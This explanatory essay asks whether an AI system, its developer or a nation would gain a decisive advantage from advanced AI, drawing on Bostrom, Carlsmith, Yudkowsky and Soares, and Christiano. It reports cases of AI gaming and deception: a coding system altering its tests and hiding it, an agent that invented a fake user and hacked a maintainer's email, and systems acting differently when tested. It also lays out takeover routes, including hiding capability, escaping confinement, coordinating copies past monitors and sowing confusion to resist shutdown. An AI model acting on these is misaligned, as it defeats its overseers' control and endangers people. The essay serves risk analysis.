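# Who would hold a decisive advantage from advanced AI: the system, its developer or a nation

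## What decisive advantage means and who might hold it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever has it could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in the debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Some people in that debate expect such a system to take control for itself. Others expect the company that builds it, or the country that controls the company, to gain the advantage, and some doubt that anyone would. The answer matters for policy because someone who fears the system will want developers to slow down, while someone who fears a rival country will want them to hurry.

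President Donald Trump took the second view on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The longer quotation in News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) shows that by "whoever" he meant a country, because just before this he had called the United States the most sophisticated country in the world.

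The sentence could also apply to other winners, which people discussed in the same few days. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over his concerns, warned in the ABC11 story that developers were building a mind at or above the human level without understanding what it wants. If he is right, the winner could be the AI system itself. The developer is the possible winner in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), a partisan article that takes Trump's side. It suggests that a chief executive who warns of extinction is also making a case for letting his own company regulate or dominate the technology.

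The word "wins" is also ambiguous. On the website for its July 2025 AI action plan, the US government described "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025). Dominance *in* AI may mean only selling the best models and chips, which is a much smaller claim than dominance *through* AI. The article came close to the larger claim when it reported that scholars in the field believe the country that loses the race will never catch up with the winner's exponential growth.

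### Advantage and singleton

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A company with 90% of a market does not have such an advantage, and neither does a state that could defeat any one of its neighbours.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a companion term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not specify who the agency is or how it behaves. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone had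 reason to enforce on everyone else. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

An advantage is a position and a singleton is an arrangement of the world, so either can exist without the other. States could form a world republic by treaty even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the rest, and the holder of an advantage might not use it. Bostrom takes the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a rough historical case. The United States might have threatened a first strike against any country that started a nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated. It could also have traded its monopoly for a strong international authority, and in 1946 it tried a version of this, the Baruch plan. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could expect to be outvoted, and the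 monopoly ended without a singleton being formed.

According to Bostrom, several things discourage human organisations from using a decisive advantage to seize power. Most people will not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. They are unsure what would follow from an unprecedented act, and many accept moral limits whatever the payoff. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells the argument for managers and highlights its main point, that an artificial system may lack many of these restraints. A single unified agent has no fellow conspirators to fear, and its designers may have given it goals that make gambling everything attractive. Whether it would find the gamble attractive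 depends on its goals, which the definition of decisive advantage does not specify.

### An advantage over whom, and when

Bostrom says only that the United States may have held a decisive advantage in 1945. Readers debated this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world had it bombed Soviet cities and quickly replenished its stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered. He guessed that losing a few more cities would have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but the exchange shows how much an advantage depends on the opponent. The same few bombs might have been decisive against a country with less strategic depth, weaker air defences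 or a government that minded casualties more.

Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage also depends on when it appears. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. An AI system could thus have a decisive advantage when nothing else like it exists and lose it a few years later, even if its abilities stay the same, once its opponents have systems of their own and have repaired the weaknesses it could exploit.

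The favourite historical example in this literature is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One commenter in Grace's reading group took it to show what superior technology can do for a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had carried diseases to which only they were immune, had seized the opposing leaders, and had gained large numbers of local allies who resented the ruling empire. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AI system would find human allies too, and might gain power by advising one side in a human war. His reply is fair up to a point, but he thereby concedes that the advantage depended partly on the condition of the conquered, so nobody could have predicted it from the Spaniards' equipment alone.

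### What the word "intelligence" covers

Trump's sentence leaves out a step between having the best AI and getting one's way, and the word "intelligence" makes the gap easy to miss because it is used in different ways. Sometimes it means skill at solving problems, as shown in proofs, code and test scores. Many AI researchers use it more broadly to mean the ability to reach goals in a wide range of circumstances. In arguments about takeover, it often means power, the ability to get outcomes even when others resist.

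Skill at problems can be very high and still leave the rest open. Bostrom imagines that someone has established that a future AI system has an IQ of 6,455, and observes that we would have no idea what it could actually do. It might be a bundle of tricks for passing intelligence tests. He therefore drops the single scale and lists six tasks that matter strategically:

- improving its own intelligence
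- strategic planning
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economically productive work

He says a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". He allows that a system might have some superpowers and lack others. For instance, a large collective of humanlike minds could be enormously productive but poor at strategy.

By the time Bostrom reaches a full superintelligence, however, he has it excel at all six, and his entry for strategic planning includes overcoming intelligent opposition. Here the broad meaning of intelligence starts to do the work of an argument. Suppose that intelligence is the ability to reach one's goals in a wide range of circumstances, and that the range includes circumstances in which other people resist. An agent that does well across that whole range then gets outcomes against resistance, which is what power is.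 "Intelligence gives power" has become true by definition. Nobody needs evidence for it, and it does not tell anyone whether a machine that proves theorems and writes software will be intelligent in the sense required. (Even the definition guarantees less than it seems to. An agent can do well on average over many situations and badly in the one that counts, such as a locked room with the power switch on the outside.)

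On the narrow meaning, the same sentence is a claim about the world that could be false. It means that whoever has the best problem-solver will prevail over people who oppose them. Whether that is true depends on what the problem-solver can access, who carries out its instructions, and how quickly plans become factories or weapons. People disagree about whether these conditions support the claim, and the answer may differ for a machine, a company and a state.

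Both meanings appear in serious writing. When Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force", the word "agency" implies the pursuit of goals, so the phrase is nearer to the broad meaning. The publisher's description of Bostrom's book instead compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and says ours might come to depend on machines in the same way. The comparison provides some evidence, since humans did not get their position by definition, but humans also had hands, language and a very long time to accumulate tools.

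### Three holders and their rivals

Here, the holder of an advantage is the agent that can direct it to its own ends. Sources often leave the holder vague. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, separates the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend) from that of takeover by humans, "by whoever controls superintelligence", but "whoever" could be a company or a government. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article on the future of war from the US Marine Corps University, likewise refers to whatever nation or group develops the AI, which leaves unclear who would end up in charge.

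The candidates differ most in whom they have to beat. An AI system acting for itself must be able to overcome humans, including the staff who can switch it off, and other AI systems, which may belong to rival companies or be assigned to monitor it.

To gain a decisive advantage, a developer must overcome its own state as well as other developers. Grace argued that the United States may have been able to dominate the world with the atomic bomb, but that any small group inside the project would have found that hard. The same discussion started from an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Such a gain would make the team equivalent to $10 trillion of effort, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a modest fraction of total output. A gain of 1,000 times would leave it smaller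 than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a team need not outproduce the whole world if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies, or steal what others make. Christiano thought it much more likely that force would be used against an economically dominant firm, and that many of its assets would be confiscated. He made an exception for a sudden change in which resources matter, which might raise a firm's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90% before anyone reacted.

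To hold a decisive advantage, a nation must overcome other nations. Trump had this contest in mind, and so did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay *the free world must prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and treats the free world's survival as at stake in the contest with China. This view assumes that a nation acts as one, which a political scientist doubted in a comment on the reading group's later post *Superintelligence 13*. He wrote that even a single country has several security agencies that compete for money and standing and keep secrets from one another.

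Each potential holder must deal with a different set of rivals first, so the same lead can be decisive in one contest and useless in another. A developer two years ahead of every competitor has won the race between developers, but it has no decisive advantage over its state if the police can still enter its buildings and a court can still take its computers. If it did overcome its state, it would then have to overcome other nations, because a decisive advantage is defined as one over the whole world.

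### The chain of control

The three holders are also connected, since a state can use a company's AI only through the company, and the company can use it only if the system follows instructions. *Superintelligence 13* summarises Bostrom's ninth chapter, which treats this connection as two agency problems. An agency problem arises when one party relies on another to carry out its wishes and the other may have aims of its own. The old problem is getting the people a sponsor employs to build what the sponsor asked for, and the new one is getting the AI system to do what its developer intends. On this account, the developer cannot solve the new problem just by watching how the system behaves, so it has to limit what the system can do or shape its goals.

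If the state takes the sponsor's place, the pair becomes a chain of control with two links, from the state to the developer and from the developer to the system. The substitution is imperfect because private investors pay for much of this work, and a government may first encounter a model when it is already finished. But a country can "win AI" in Trump's sense only if both links hold. If the developer can direct the system but the state cannot direct the developer, the people who run the company hold whatever advantage there is. Neither the company nor the country holds it if the developer cannot direct the system, even if the two are on good terms.

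Trump has addressed the first link, the government's power over companies. The day after his remark, he wrote in a post reproduced by Townhall: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" As a claim about law, this is fairly strong as long as the state still has its courts and police. But it does not cover the second link, a company's control over its system. A government can prosecute a company for failing to control its system, but that won't make the system any better controlled. According to ABC11, Trump also said that winning would itself help address the technology's risks, which assumes that the winner controls what it has built.

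### What widens a lead and what closes it

The size of the lead, taken as given so far, would depend on two opposing processes. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If each round is faster or brings larger gains than the last, a developer's lead of a few months could become more and more valuable. Grace asked her readers why intelligence should grow explosively when invested money, which also compounds, grows at a steady rate. One reply was that a mind improving its own design is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look like an explosion to anyone from before the modern economy. Grace also noted that until a system contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest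 of the world is improving about as fast.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to rivals and users, through sale, copying, theft or independent invention. It can happen without ill will, as when a company sells access to its best model or an engineer changes employers. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Bostrom supposed that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies its own security depended on. It would have to act before they got too close to be stopped.

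## The case that the AI system would hold it

People who expect the AI system to take the advantage for itself expect the second link in the chain of control to break, so that a developer ends up with a system it cannot direct. Bostrom worked this out as a scenario in 2014, and Paul Christiano argued for it again in three public lectures in November 2026. Their accounts differ over the speed and the number of systems involved, but they rest on much the same premises:

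1. The system has goals that conflict with ours.
2. Its developer, and everyone else with authority over it, fails to control it.
3. Copies of the system act together.
4. A route exists from access to computers to physical resources.
5. The systems can overcome humans and other AI systems combined.

Any of these premises could be true without the others. A system might pursue a goal its developer never intended but never leave the developer's computers, or it might escape but be unable to obtain anything except more computer time. Premise 3 matters less if a single system becomes strong enough to need no help, as in Bostrom's scenario.

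### Bostrom's scenario

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build what Bostrom calls a seed AI, which at first relies on them for most of its improvements but does more of the work itself as it gets better. The second phase begins when the system designs AI better than its programmers do. Its abilities may then rise very quickly through recursive self-improvement. It doesn't need to start with all six of the superpowers listed earlier, because a system that is good enough at improving its own intelligence can give itself the other five.

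Next, the system prepares covertly. It makes a long-term plan, and if its programmers would object to the plan, it hides how capable it has become and acts cooperatively. If they keep it on an isolated computer, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, or hack its way out. Once connected, it can copy itself onto other machines, make or steal money, and pay people to do physical work. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. The system designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the products. The mixture assembles itself into a crude machine that can build better ones.

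The last phase begins when the system is strong enough to drop the secrecy. It might attack people with weapons it has prepared. It might instead ignore people and cover the planet with its own factories and power stations, which would kill them as clearing a forest kills the animals living there.

Bostrom tells readers not to put much weight on the details, because a superintelligent planner would find a better plan than he can. That is fair, but it makes premise 4 hard to argue with. If a biologist showed that the protein route would fail, that would rule out one example without refuting the conclusion. The researcher Carl Shulman accepted a stricter standard in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcast host Patel. He said that if a takeover is likely, it should not be hard to come up with sample routes. His own include cyber attacks on physical infrastructure, armies of robots,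 biological weapons held as a threat of mutual destruction, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. The last could work without any new biology, as long as a government thought it was getting a good deal.

### Where the conflicting goals would come from

All these routes depend on the system having goals its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend that premise at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

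They start from how developers make these systems. Developers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line, and they do not know what most of the numbers do. In an interview with Mounk, Soares compares this to turning knobs for a year until the machine talks, after which nobody can work out why it threatens a reporter. According to the book, training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks also trains it to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. But that goal may be only loosely related to the one its trainers intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Most goals that a system might learn by accident, pursued without limit, would use up matter and energy that humans need to live.

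Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. Someone playing a strong chess program cannot predict which moves will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose. The comparison suits contests where both sides start with equal resources, but a system on a company's servers starts with far fewer than humans have, and the comparison does not show how it would get more.

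In Persuasion, Soares gives a smaller example of misdirected goals. Users have reported that a coding system altered the test meant to check its solution. When they complained, it apologised, then did the same thing again and concealed it. He infers that the system in some sense knows what its users want and does something else anyway. The example supports this, but it does not show that the system has goals that extend beyond the task. It would bear on takeover only if training on longer, more open-ended work turned the tendency to take shortcuts into a goal that the system would fight people to achieve.

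Soares's MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think loss of control is the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, because the field barely understands its systems and has no robust way to steer them. Other people who take fast progress seriously are less sure. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AI systems that vastly outnumbered and outthought us would treat us. Part of their dispute was over how much it matters that current systems mostly seem pretty nice.

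Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case into steps, so a reader can accept some and reject others. It concerns systems that have advanced skills, make plans, and understand how power would help those plans. They need not value power for its own sake, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Each of the six steps has odds that assume the earlier ones hold:

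| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's odds |
|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
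| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His fifth step bears most directly on who would hold decisive power. He gave it 40%, so he thought it more likely than not that people would contain even AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. He also counts the power of all such systems together, so humanity could lose control in his scenario even if no single system, or group acting as one, had a decisive advantage over the rest.

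### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano has worked in the industry he warns about. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. From 9 to 11 November, speaking for himself, he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton co-founded.

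The first lecture, which Christiano and Wiblin published, opens with the claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. It defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. If Donald Trump wanted to stop them, he would be as ineffective as an audience member trying to stop the US military. This is much like Bostrom's complete world domination, except that it doesn't require the AI systems to be united. Humans call the shots today without agreeing on much, and no person or country dominates all the others. AI systems could run the world in the same divided way, so they would hold a decisive advantage only if they acted together.

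Christiano put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He does not expect them to take the very fastest path, so he hopes the figure is much lower, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He said he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events on which to base an estimate. In his introduction to the lectures, Rob Wiblin at one point mentions driving the risk down from 50% without stating Christiano's condition about how developers build AI.

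His estimates for the path he expects are lower, but they have been rising. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he was telling Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that if nobody slowed down, there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year. His timelines had been much longer in an earlier conversation with Patel, in *Paul Christiano*, where he gave a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

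The evidence that moved him was mostly about the speed of AI progress. According to Infobae, he cited a Center for AI Safety test in his second lecture, made up of jobs that take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. He also said that AI had advanced more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. He argued that the same could happen in AI research and raised his odds of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he called the data low-confidence. A study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the doubts of critics, who point to heavy redactions in the public report and to spending on computers that is growing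 even faster. Fast progress would leave people less time to notice a conflict with their AI systems, but it isn't evidence that the systems would want one.

Christiano's account of this is more ordinary than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He argues that because training rewards high scores, it produces systems that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells his example, from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge, and the human who maintained the code stood in the way. The agent invented a second user to vouch for its request and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano thinks the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging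 Face in July followed most of the course of a takeover attempt but, unlike this one, had not yet come to treat people as obstacles.

A far stronger system that wanted to control its own scores might seize the computers that do the scoring, and it would then have a reason to disable anyone who could take them back. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that mostly sides with Christiano, identifies the possibility that such an incident escalates as a likely crux for sceptics. It also lists milder outcomes, which the cheating seen so far doesn't rule out: the system might collect its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that the risk is too great, or people might notice before the damage is irreversible.

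Christiano sees four advantages that AI systems would have against humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that current systems are already adept at complex cyber attacks on companies and governments. Stronger ones could also run manipulation campaigns, devise new kinds of weapons, and take over robots and other infrastructure. A system can use hacking to get more computers and money, and persuasion to recruit people who will act for it. If it can take over existing robots, it does not need to build an army from nothing. New weapons might let it threaten people it cannot persuade.

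He also said that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that are better than the best humans at everything and think much faster. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he had told reporters in October that within six to 18 months humanity might find it very hard to prevail against AI systems that wanted to escape control or fight openly. The October claim is about premise 5. It covers only systems that want to escape or fight, so premise 1 needs a separate argument.

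### Why people might not switch it off

Christiano gives several reasons why turning the machines off is harder than it sounds, starting with the difficulty of noticing that anything is wrong. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A developer may therefore see good behaviour in the laboratory and different behaviour after release. AI might also go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in only a few months, leaving a government little time to establish what is happening and agree on a response.

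Once the authorities act, the system can turn them against one another. Christiano imagines a government taking dramatic steps to shut AI down while the system spreads confusion and recruits human allies. An ordinary person could not tell whether an AI was out of control or the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Both explanations would be believable, and the system would only have to reinforce whichever one people already preferred.

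The remaining difficulties don't depend on the system being cunning. People who depend on AI lose something by switching it off, and they lose more if other companies and countries keep theirs running. A company that stops work on a dangerous model still has the model, which a foreign government might steal. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading developers is not good enough to prevent this. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides development is unsafe after an adversary already has the key technology. The United States would then have to choose between continuing dangerous development and stopping while its adversary continued.

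In this account, human disagreement provides much of the system's protection, as it did for the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru. People could therefore weaken the system's position by preparing to halt AI development together, even if they didn't understand its mind at all. Barnett and Scher propose building an "Off Switch" for this purpose, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. Christiano himself advises slowing down now, by not training bigger and smarter models, until people have the means to slow down later.

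### Starting from the owner's resources

An AI system could gain a decisive advantage with far less permission than a company or a state would need. It needs no legal standing or votes, and its developer does not have to have the most customers. A model from the third-placed developer could be enough, if it were capable enough and nobody was watching it closely. It also starts with access to whatever its owner has given it, which may include data centres, passwords, payment accounts and customers' trust. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra making a version of this argument: as a company hands more of its work to AI agents, a rogue group of them could come to control its operations and the development of its later systems. By then governments and armies might depend entirely on those systems, which would let the agents seize "hard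 power".

But the system owns nothing. Its accounts are in other people's names, and an engineer can take back the computers without going to court. A company can openly defend its property with lawyers and a state can openly defend its territory with soldiers, but the system has to rely on secrecy to keep the resources it uses until it can hold them by force. This is why Bostrom's scenario has a separate phase for covert preparation. If people discover the plan during that phase, the system may lose everything at once, whereas a company whose plans leak keeps its property.

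### Whether other AI systems would defend humans

Developers already use some AI systems to check others, and Christiano expects them to rely on this more as the work becomes too hard for humans to follow. If the checking systems are loyal, a system that attempts a takeover would face opposition from equally capable machines as well as humans.

Shulman replies, in the interview with Patel, that this relies on the AI system set to police the others doing as it is told. If training has left all the systems inclined to take over, and they detect a chance to act at the same time, none of them will stop the others. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together because they have the same trained weights, and therefore the same flaws. A copy might also predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself, so the copies could coordinate with little or no communication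 for anyone to intercept.

But copies do not necessarily want the same thing. If each one wants a high score on its own task, a copy whose task is to catch cheats has good reason to report the others. Copies share a cause only if they want the world to be a certain way, no matter who brings it about, or if each expects to gain from seizing power together. Systems from different companies would need to strike a bargain, and they would then have to fear one another as Bostrom's human conspirators do. The objection is therefore strongest where developers set differently trained systems to watch one another from the start, and weak where a company uses a model to guard copies of itself. Even loyal defenders have to be in the right place with the authority to act, so a system that only answers customers' emails will not protect a power grid.

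### Whether AI can do without the people who supply it

AI systems run on chips from a small number of factories, and data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People do most of the work of supplying these. A system that killed everyone next year would probably stop running soon afterwards, so it seems to have a strong reason to keep its suppliers alive and content.

An AI system might not need human factories for long. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might design biological machinery that grows and copies itself as living cells do. Cells show that such machinery is possible, but nobody knows how long it would take to design or how many experiments would fail first. The argument depends on how quickly reasoning can replace laboratory work.

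A less ambitious reply seems stronger to me as an argument from ordinary history: conquerors have usually left the farmers on the land.

Christiano's definition of a takeover does not require anyone to die. A system could get people to run the power stations by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and could replace them with robots later or not at all. In Cotra's scenario, governments would also depend on AI for their administration and defence, so they could not cut off its electricity without disabling themselves.

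This version takes time, though it requires no new science. As long as the system relies on people to run the factories, they can strike, sabotage the equipment or cut the power, and the system must prevent this everywhere. Steckler doubts that a rogue AI could take and use military force in the way these scenarios require, though he considers poorly controlled AI in military settings a serious danger even without a takeover. He and Cotra disagree largely about how much work governments and armies will hand over to AI, and whether they will keep people who can do that work without it.

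## The case that the developer would hold it

A developer already has the computers, money and legal standing that a rogue AI system would lack. People who expect these to give a developer decisive power make two arguments. The commercial argument is that one company will take the market for AI and become too rich for anyone to resist. The political argument is that the few people who run a developer will use its systems to seize a state. The arguments need separate evidence because dominating a market doesn't give a company control of the police, and a chief executive might be able to stage a coup even if the company doesn't lead the market.

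### How one company could take the market

A large AI model costs a great deal to train but little to run for each additional customer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spending on computing for the best models had been roughly tripling every year. A company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer, and it can sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the market or the cost of training will grow faster.

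Customers can also strengthen the leader by using its product. Their questions and corrections provide data for training the next model, which may then attract more customers. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a market with several competitors becomes a monopoly once this loop is strong enough. The simulation tests a fivefold range of strengths for the loop but does not measure where real companies fall in it. Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data is the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that followers can gain on the leader if each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before.

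Some customers stay with an AI service out of habit, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second one. But a chatbot gets little better for one person when her friends use it too, so AI services mostly lack what makes a big social network hard to leave.

Recursive self-improvement could give the leader a different kind of advantage. Korinek and Vipra call it an intelligence feedback loop and think it may widen a lead as long as research does not become harder too quickly. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Anthropic put its share for May 2026 above 80%. Both figures come from the companies and measure the amount of code rather than research progress. The loop matters more than scale for a decisive advantage because automated research could give a company abilities that nobody else has, while low costs per customer could give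 it a monopoly on something its rivals also know how to make.

However, better AI need not produce bigger companies. In the theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a firm prefers the size at which, roughly, its output per unit of size is highest. That size depends on how well the firm's members coordinate on average, but making them more skilled does not change it, as long as the mix of members stays the same. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast, but it suggests that a developer hoping to absorb much of the economy would need systems that make a huge organisation easier to run, as well as systems that do each job better.

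### Competition so far

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Based on their ratings, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which companies selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost.

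The leaders were still changing places two years later. In early September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its index with 53 points, and by the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. A free model that good limits what the leaders can charge for routine work, though not for jobs that only the best model can do.

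Korinek and Vipra warn that early competition in AI may not last. Digital platforms in the early 2000s also attracted many entrants, which accepted losses for years because each hoped to be the survivor. Then a few companies came to dominate the market and began to earn monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI if training costs exceed what investors will pay.

### Who keeps the gains

Even a company that wins its market may keep little of what its invention is worth. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. This is an average for the American economy, so there could be exceptions. If AI were worth $10 trillion a year to society, its developers would keep $200 billion at that rate,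 which would be an enormous profit but a small share of the new wealth.

David Teece, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), explained that when rivals can copy an invention, the inventor may earn less than the companies that own what is usually needed to sell it, such as factories, repair services and a sales network. He called these complementary assets. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s and left the business within about a decade, while General Electric, which already sold and serviced X-ray equipment, became a leading supplier.

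In AI, the complementary assets include chips, data centres, the software that offices already use, and customers' own records. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to late July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic was reportedly on course to take in over a whole year. A high market share does not prove that a company can dictate terms, since the company may simply be more efficient than its rivals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, suggests that finding out whether it can requires tracing who supplies whom.

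Google partly avoids Teece's problem because it designs its own AI chips and owns popular email, office and video services. It may therefore be better placed than a developer that has a slightly better model but rents everything else.

### From market leader to ruler

The leading developers are still small compared with a large state. Unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026), and one source put Anthropic's run rate at more than $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both figures are unaudited run rates, which scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in a year.

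The two figures total about $135 billion. The US government spends that much in a week, and about $7 trillion a year. US GDP is above $30 trillion, more than 200 times the companies' combined total. Even this comparison overstates the companies' relative size, because their revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers, while GDP avoids counting such payments twice.

OpenAI's run rate was only about $6 billion in 2024, so the gap could narrow quickly if the growth continued. Korinek and Vipra consider a future in which AI can do any cognitive work and the market for it becomes the entire economy. They expect concentration in that market to bring whoever controls the systems "an unprecedented accumulation of power". In that future the company would no longer be small, but it would still need some way to use its income to make others obey it.

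*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) describes how AI companies can weaken states by lobbying, threatening to move abroad, making a country's economy depend on them, and keeping the workings of their models secret. These methods give a company much less influence over a government that uses force against it than over one that is willing to bargain, so a company that wants to rule also needs a way to overcome force.

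### How a few people could seize a state

In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, the researcher Tom Davidson starts his political argument with how coups work without AI. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he explains that plotters have to convince soldiers that the rest of the army has already accepted the new rulers. They take the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. Soldiers who dislike the coup stay in their barracks because each thinks the others have gone along with it, so a tenth of an army can prevail over a majority that would have resisted if its members had known what the others thought.

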